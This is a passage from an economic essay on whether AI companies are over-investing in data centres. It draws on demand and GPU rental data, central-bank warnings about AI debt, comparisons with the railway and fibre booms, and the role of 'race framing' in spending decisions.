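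Separate calculations don't solve the problem. A company might triple its capacity because it expects AI to become three times as productive, or because it expects to take its rivals' customers. The formula gives the same answer in both cases, even though only one of the five companies could be right that it will be the sole survivor.

The paper is more useful as a prediction to check. In its model, the AI sector's annual output grows from about $870 billion before the boom to $2.34 trillion by the end of 2027. Even if AI then makes no further leap, American GDP gains about five percentage points of extra growth by 2030. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated AI's effects task by task, expected it to raise productivity across the economy by only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. If he is roughly right, companies are investing far too much.

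### Demand, debt and productivity in late 2026

Customers are using far more AI than they did two years ago. According to Zhang and colleagues, traffic on OpenRouter rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. The number of tokens Google reports processing across its products grew at least as fast, so OpenRouter isn't an outlier. Over the same period, the price of AI of a given quality fell by about 70% a year. Some of the growth comes from agents that use many tokens for each task, and some from better models. But if falling prices caused much of it, demand is fairly elastic, and the BIS's lower estimate is more plausible than its higher one.

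Supply may be starting to catch up with demand. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" in the market for Nvidia's advanced chips. But rental prices that week were mixed. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of a B200 chip at $9.52 an hour and the newer B300 at $10.85. The older H100 and H200 both became more expensive.

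GPU rental prices are also uncertain. In mid-October, one index of actual H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price in a separate sample was $3.53 (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). A few weeks of conflicting prices aren't enough to show that there is a glut of GPUs.

Alphabet's claim in October that demand exceeded its capacity is also weaker evidence than it seems. A shortage may mean that companies have built too little so far, but the BIS warns that it can also lead them to build too much later. Companies sign long contracts to secure chips and electricity, and those contracts still bind them if demand is lower than expected.

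Data centres can be busy even if companies have built more than they need. A lab can nearly always use spare chips to train its next model or run more experiments. If a race is causing labs to over-invest, work for the race will fill their data centres. A more informative measure would be the share of capacity that serves customers who pay more than the service costs.

Revenue has to cover the equipment's falling value as well as the cost of running it. The five companies' spending for 2025 and 2026 comes to about $1.14 trillion. If 65% of that goes on servers and networking equipment, as at Alphabet in the third quarter, the equipment will lose about $120 billion in value a year over a six-year life, or almost $250 billion a year over a three-year life. Outsiders can't easily tell whether AI revenue covers these costs, because the large companies mix much of it with other cloud, software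 and advertising sales.

A revenue shortfall wouldn't prove over-investment. Goswami (2026) argues in *The AI Investment Cycle* that investment running ahead of revenue is neither unusual nor necessarily irrational. A company that expects its number of customers to double has to buy the equipment before the new customers arrive.

Central banks are particularly worried about debt. The Bank of England estimates that the largest technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, as Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports. Lichtenberg's *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank counts another $4 trillion or more in AI commitments that don't appear on the companies' balance sheets. Technology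 companies promise payments to data-centre developers and chipmakers, who then borrow against those promises.

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing is "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge" while share prices depend on very ambitious earnings. At the US Federal Reserve's October meeting, almost all participants discussed the risk that returns on AI investment would disappoint investors (CFi.CN's *美联储刚示警、欧央行又补刀* (2026)). The ECB thinks a credit-driven boom could well end in overcapacity and losses for lenders even if AI transforms the economy.

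AI's estimated benefits are much larger for single tasks than for whole economies. The BIS reports that people often save 20–50% of their time on tasks when they use AI, while estimates of its long-run effect on total productivity growth are usually below 1%. The gap may exist because workers spend the time they save checking the results, or because the task is only a small part of their job.

More companies now tell investors that AI has made them more productive, though executives have an obvious reason to say so. In the United States, productivity has grown faster in industries more exposed to AI. Employment has grown more slowly in those industries, so part of the gain may come from doing the same work with fewer people.

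Much of this evidence would look the same in a sound boom. The table lists signs that would be harder to explain without over-investment.

| Evidence | Why a sound boom could produce it | Better evidence of excess |
|---|---|---|
| **Spending ahead of revenue** | Companies build before customers arrive | Revenue per chip keeps falling as capacity grows |
| **Busy data centres** | Customers want the service | Little of the work is for paying customers |
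| **Lower rents for old chips** | Better chips have replaced them | Rents for new chips fall below their cost |
| **Heavy borrowing** | Data centres cost more than companies earn in a year | Borrowers need new loans to repay old ones |
| **Low measured productivity** | Businesses need time to reorganise | Experienced customers cut their AI budgets |

For now, the unsold servers come closest to matching an entry in the last column. A few more months of price data would show whether the problem is temporary.

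### Railways, fibre and chips

The BIS compares the AI boom with the canal boom of the 1830s, the British railway boom of the 1840s, the American boom of the 1920s and the dotcom boom of the 1990s. The four earlier booms all began with a real technological breakthrough, attracted more capital than commercial returns could justify, and ended in recession. Central Banking's *Race for investment could turn AI boom into bust* reports Rungcharoenkitkul's finding that AI investment is on track to surpass earlier technology booms. But the earlier booms are famous partly because they ended badly, so they can't show how often heavy investment in a new technology fails.

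British railway investors usually paid a small deposit for a new share and owed the rest later. Hundreds of companies raised money this way in the mid-1840s. Established railways also promoted new lines to keep rivals out of their territory. At the peak in 1847, railway construction took about 7% of national income, roughly three times the share of American GDP that AI investment is expected to reach this year. When the companies demanded the rest of the money, many shareholders had to sell, and by 1850 railway shares had lost about two-thirds of their 1845 value.

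Companies never built about a third of the railway lines that Parliament had approved, and some of the lines they built duplicated existing routes. But the network roughly tripled between 1843 and 1850, to about 6,000 miles. Passengers and manufacturers benefited from it long after the original shareholders had lost money, and trains still run on many of the routes.

American telecoms companies made a similar mistake in the late 1990s, when they borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Internet traffic was doubling about once a year, not every hundred days as many people claimed, and new equipment allowed each fibre to carry far more data. By 2002 most of the new fibre was unused, and Global Crossing and WorldCom had gone bankrupt. Their shareholders lost nearly everything and their lenders lost billions. New owners bought networks for a small fraction of what they had cost to build, which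 helped make internet access cheap.

The telecoms boom is the closer parallel, because demand grew very quickly and still fell short of the forecasts, while technical progress added capacity that nobody had planned for. AI also gains unplanned capacity when a lab finds a way to serve more customers with each chip, and copying makes the problem worse by spreading that method to every other lab.

Servers don't last nearly as long as cables, though. If customers arrive five years late, a cable that lasts 25 years still has four-fifths of its life left. A server that lasts six years has only a sixth left, and one that lasts four years is already worn out or obsolete. Data-centre buildings and grid connections last much longer, but they account for the smaller part of the spending. An AI bust would therefore leave less equipment that is still useful, per dollar spent, than the railway or telecoms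 busts did.

So far, chips have kept their value better than pessimists expected. Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022, when it cost around $30,000. At $2.74 an hour, an H100 rented 80% of the time still brings in about $19,000 a year, before electricity and other running costs. Older chips could lose value quickly if the oversupply lasts, because customers give them up first when newer ones become cheap.

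Models lose value much faster than chips. Zhang and colleagues found that developers typically stop offering a version after about sixteen months, when it has little value left. They also estimate that a single version loses 96% of its value a year, while the ability to build the next one loses 40–50% a year if the developer stops improving it. After a bust, researchers would still know how to train good models, and anyone could still download the open-weight ones.

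The losses could also spread beyond technology companies. According to the BIS, private funds that lend directly to companies have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. American households hold more of their wealth in shares than they did before the dotcom crash.

### How much of any excess comes from race framing

Even proof of over-investment wouldn't show that race framing had caused it, because contest incentives, cheap finance and optimism about demand can all lead companies to spend too much. Railway and telecoms investors lost fortunes without believing that one country or company was about to win a race permanently.

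Competition for customers can lead companies to invest far too much in AI, even if nobody describes AI as a race. Goswami calls this a strategic trap, because investing heavily is the best choice for any large company, whatever its rivals do.

Rungcharoenkitkul's model assumes that a few companies will take most of the market. The BIS annual report is more cautious, attributing the investment race partly to the "perception" that only a few will dominate. If that perception is wrong, and talk of a race helped create it, then some of the excess investment that the model attributes to competition is instead due to framing.

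Race framing could also affect AI investment by lowering companies' borrowing costs. If lenders think a government is determined to win the race, they may expect it to rescue its leading AI companies, and so charge them less interest. The lower rate would look like ordinary cheap credit, even though race framing had caused it.

The excess can't be divided neatly among its causes, because they interact. If companies were spending $250 billion too much, for example, the excess might fall to $220 billion without race framing, to $120 billion without cheap finance, or to $100 billion without excessive optimism. These reductions add up to $310 billion, more than the whole excess, because optimism raises spending less when companies can't borrow enough to act on it. It is more useful to ask how much spending would change if only the race framing changed.

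DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 came close to testing whether current AI investment is excessive. It was a clear case of fast copying, so companies that had been spending for a lasting lead should have cut their plans. Instead, within three weeks, Alphabet and Amazon announced capital budgets of about $75 billion and $100 billion for 2025, well above what they had spent in 2024. Race framing might have led them to ignore the evidence. But they might also have reasoned that cheaper AI would attract more customers, who would need more data centres. Usage has grown a lot since then, which supports the second explanation.

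Race framing probably explains the smaller part of any excess investment. Experiments that change only the wording usually find modest effects, while contest models can produce a large excess without any change in wording. This judgement is tentative because the experiments didn't study capital budgets and much of the models' result is built into their assumptions.

A convincing test of whether race framing increases investment would compare companies that face the same demand, borrowing costs and rivals but describe the competition differently. Researchers would need the forecasts that boards saw when they approved spending, including estimates of how many months a lead would last. If critics are right about race framing, boards that talk about winning should expect longer leads and spend more than boards with the same demand forecast. They should also cut spending less when a rival catches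 up sooner than expected.

What companies buy may reveal more about why they are investing than how much they spend. Cheap finance mainly encourages investment in long-lived assets, such as buildings and power supplies. Optimism about demand encourages companies to buy chips to serve customers. A mistaken belief in a lasting lead should show up most clearly in spending on training runs, because followers can copy the results, and a company that expected copying would economise there first. Outsiders can't yet make this comparison because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, no developer discloses how much of its development budget goes into individual model versions.
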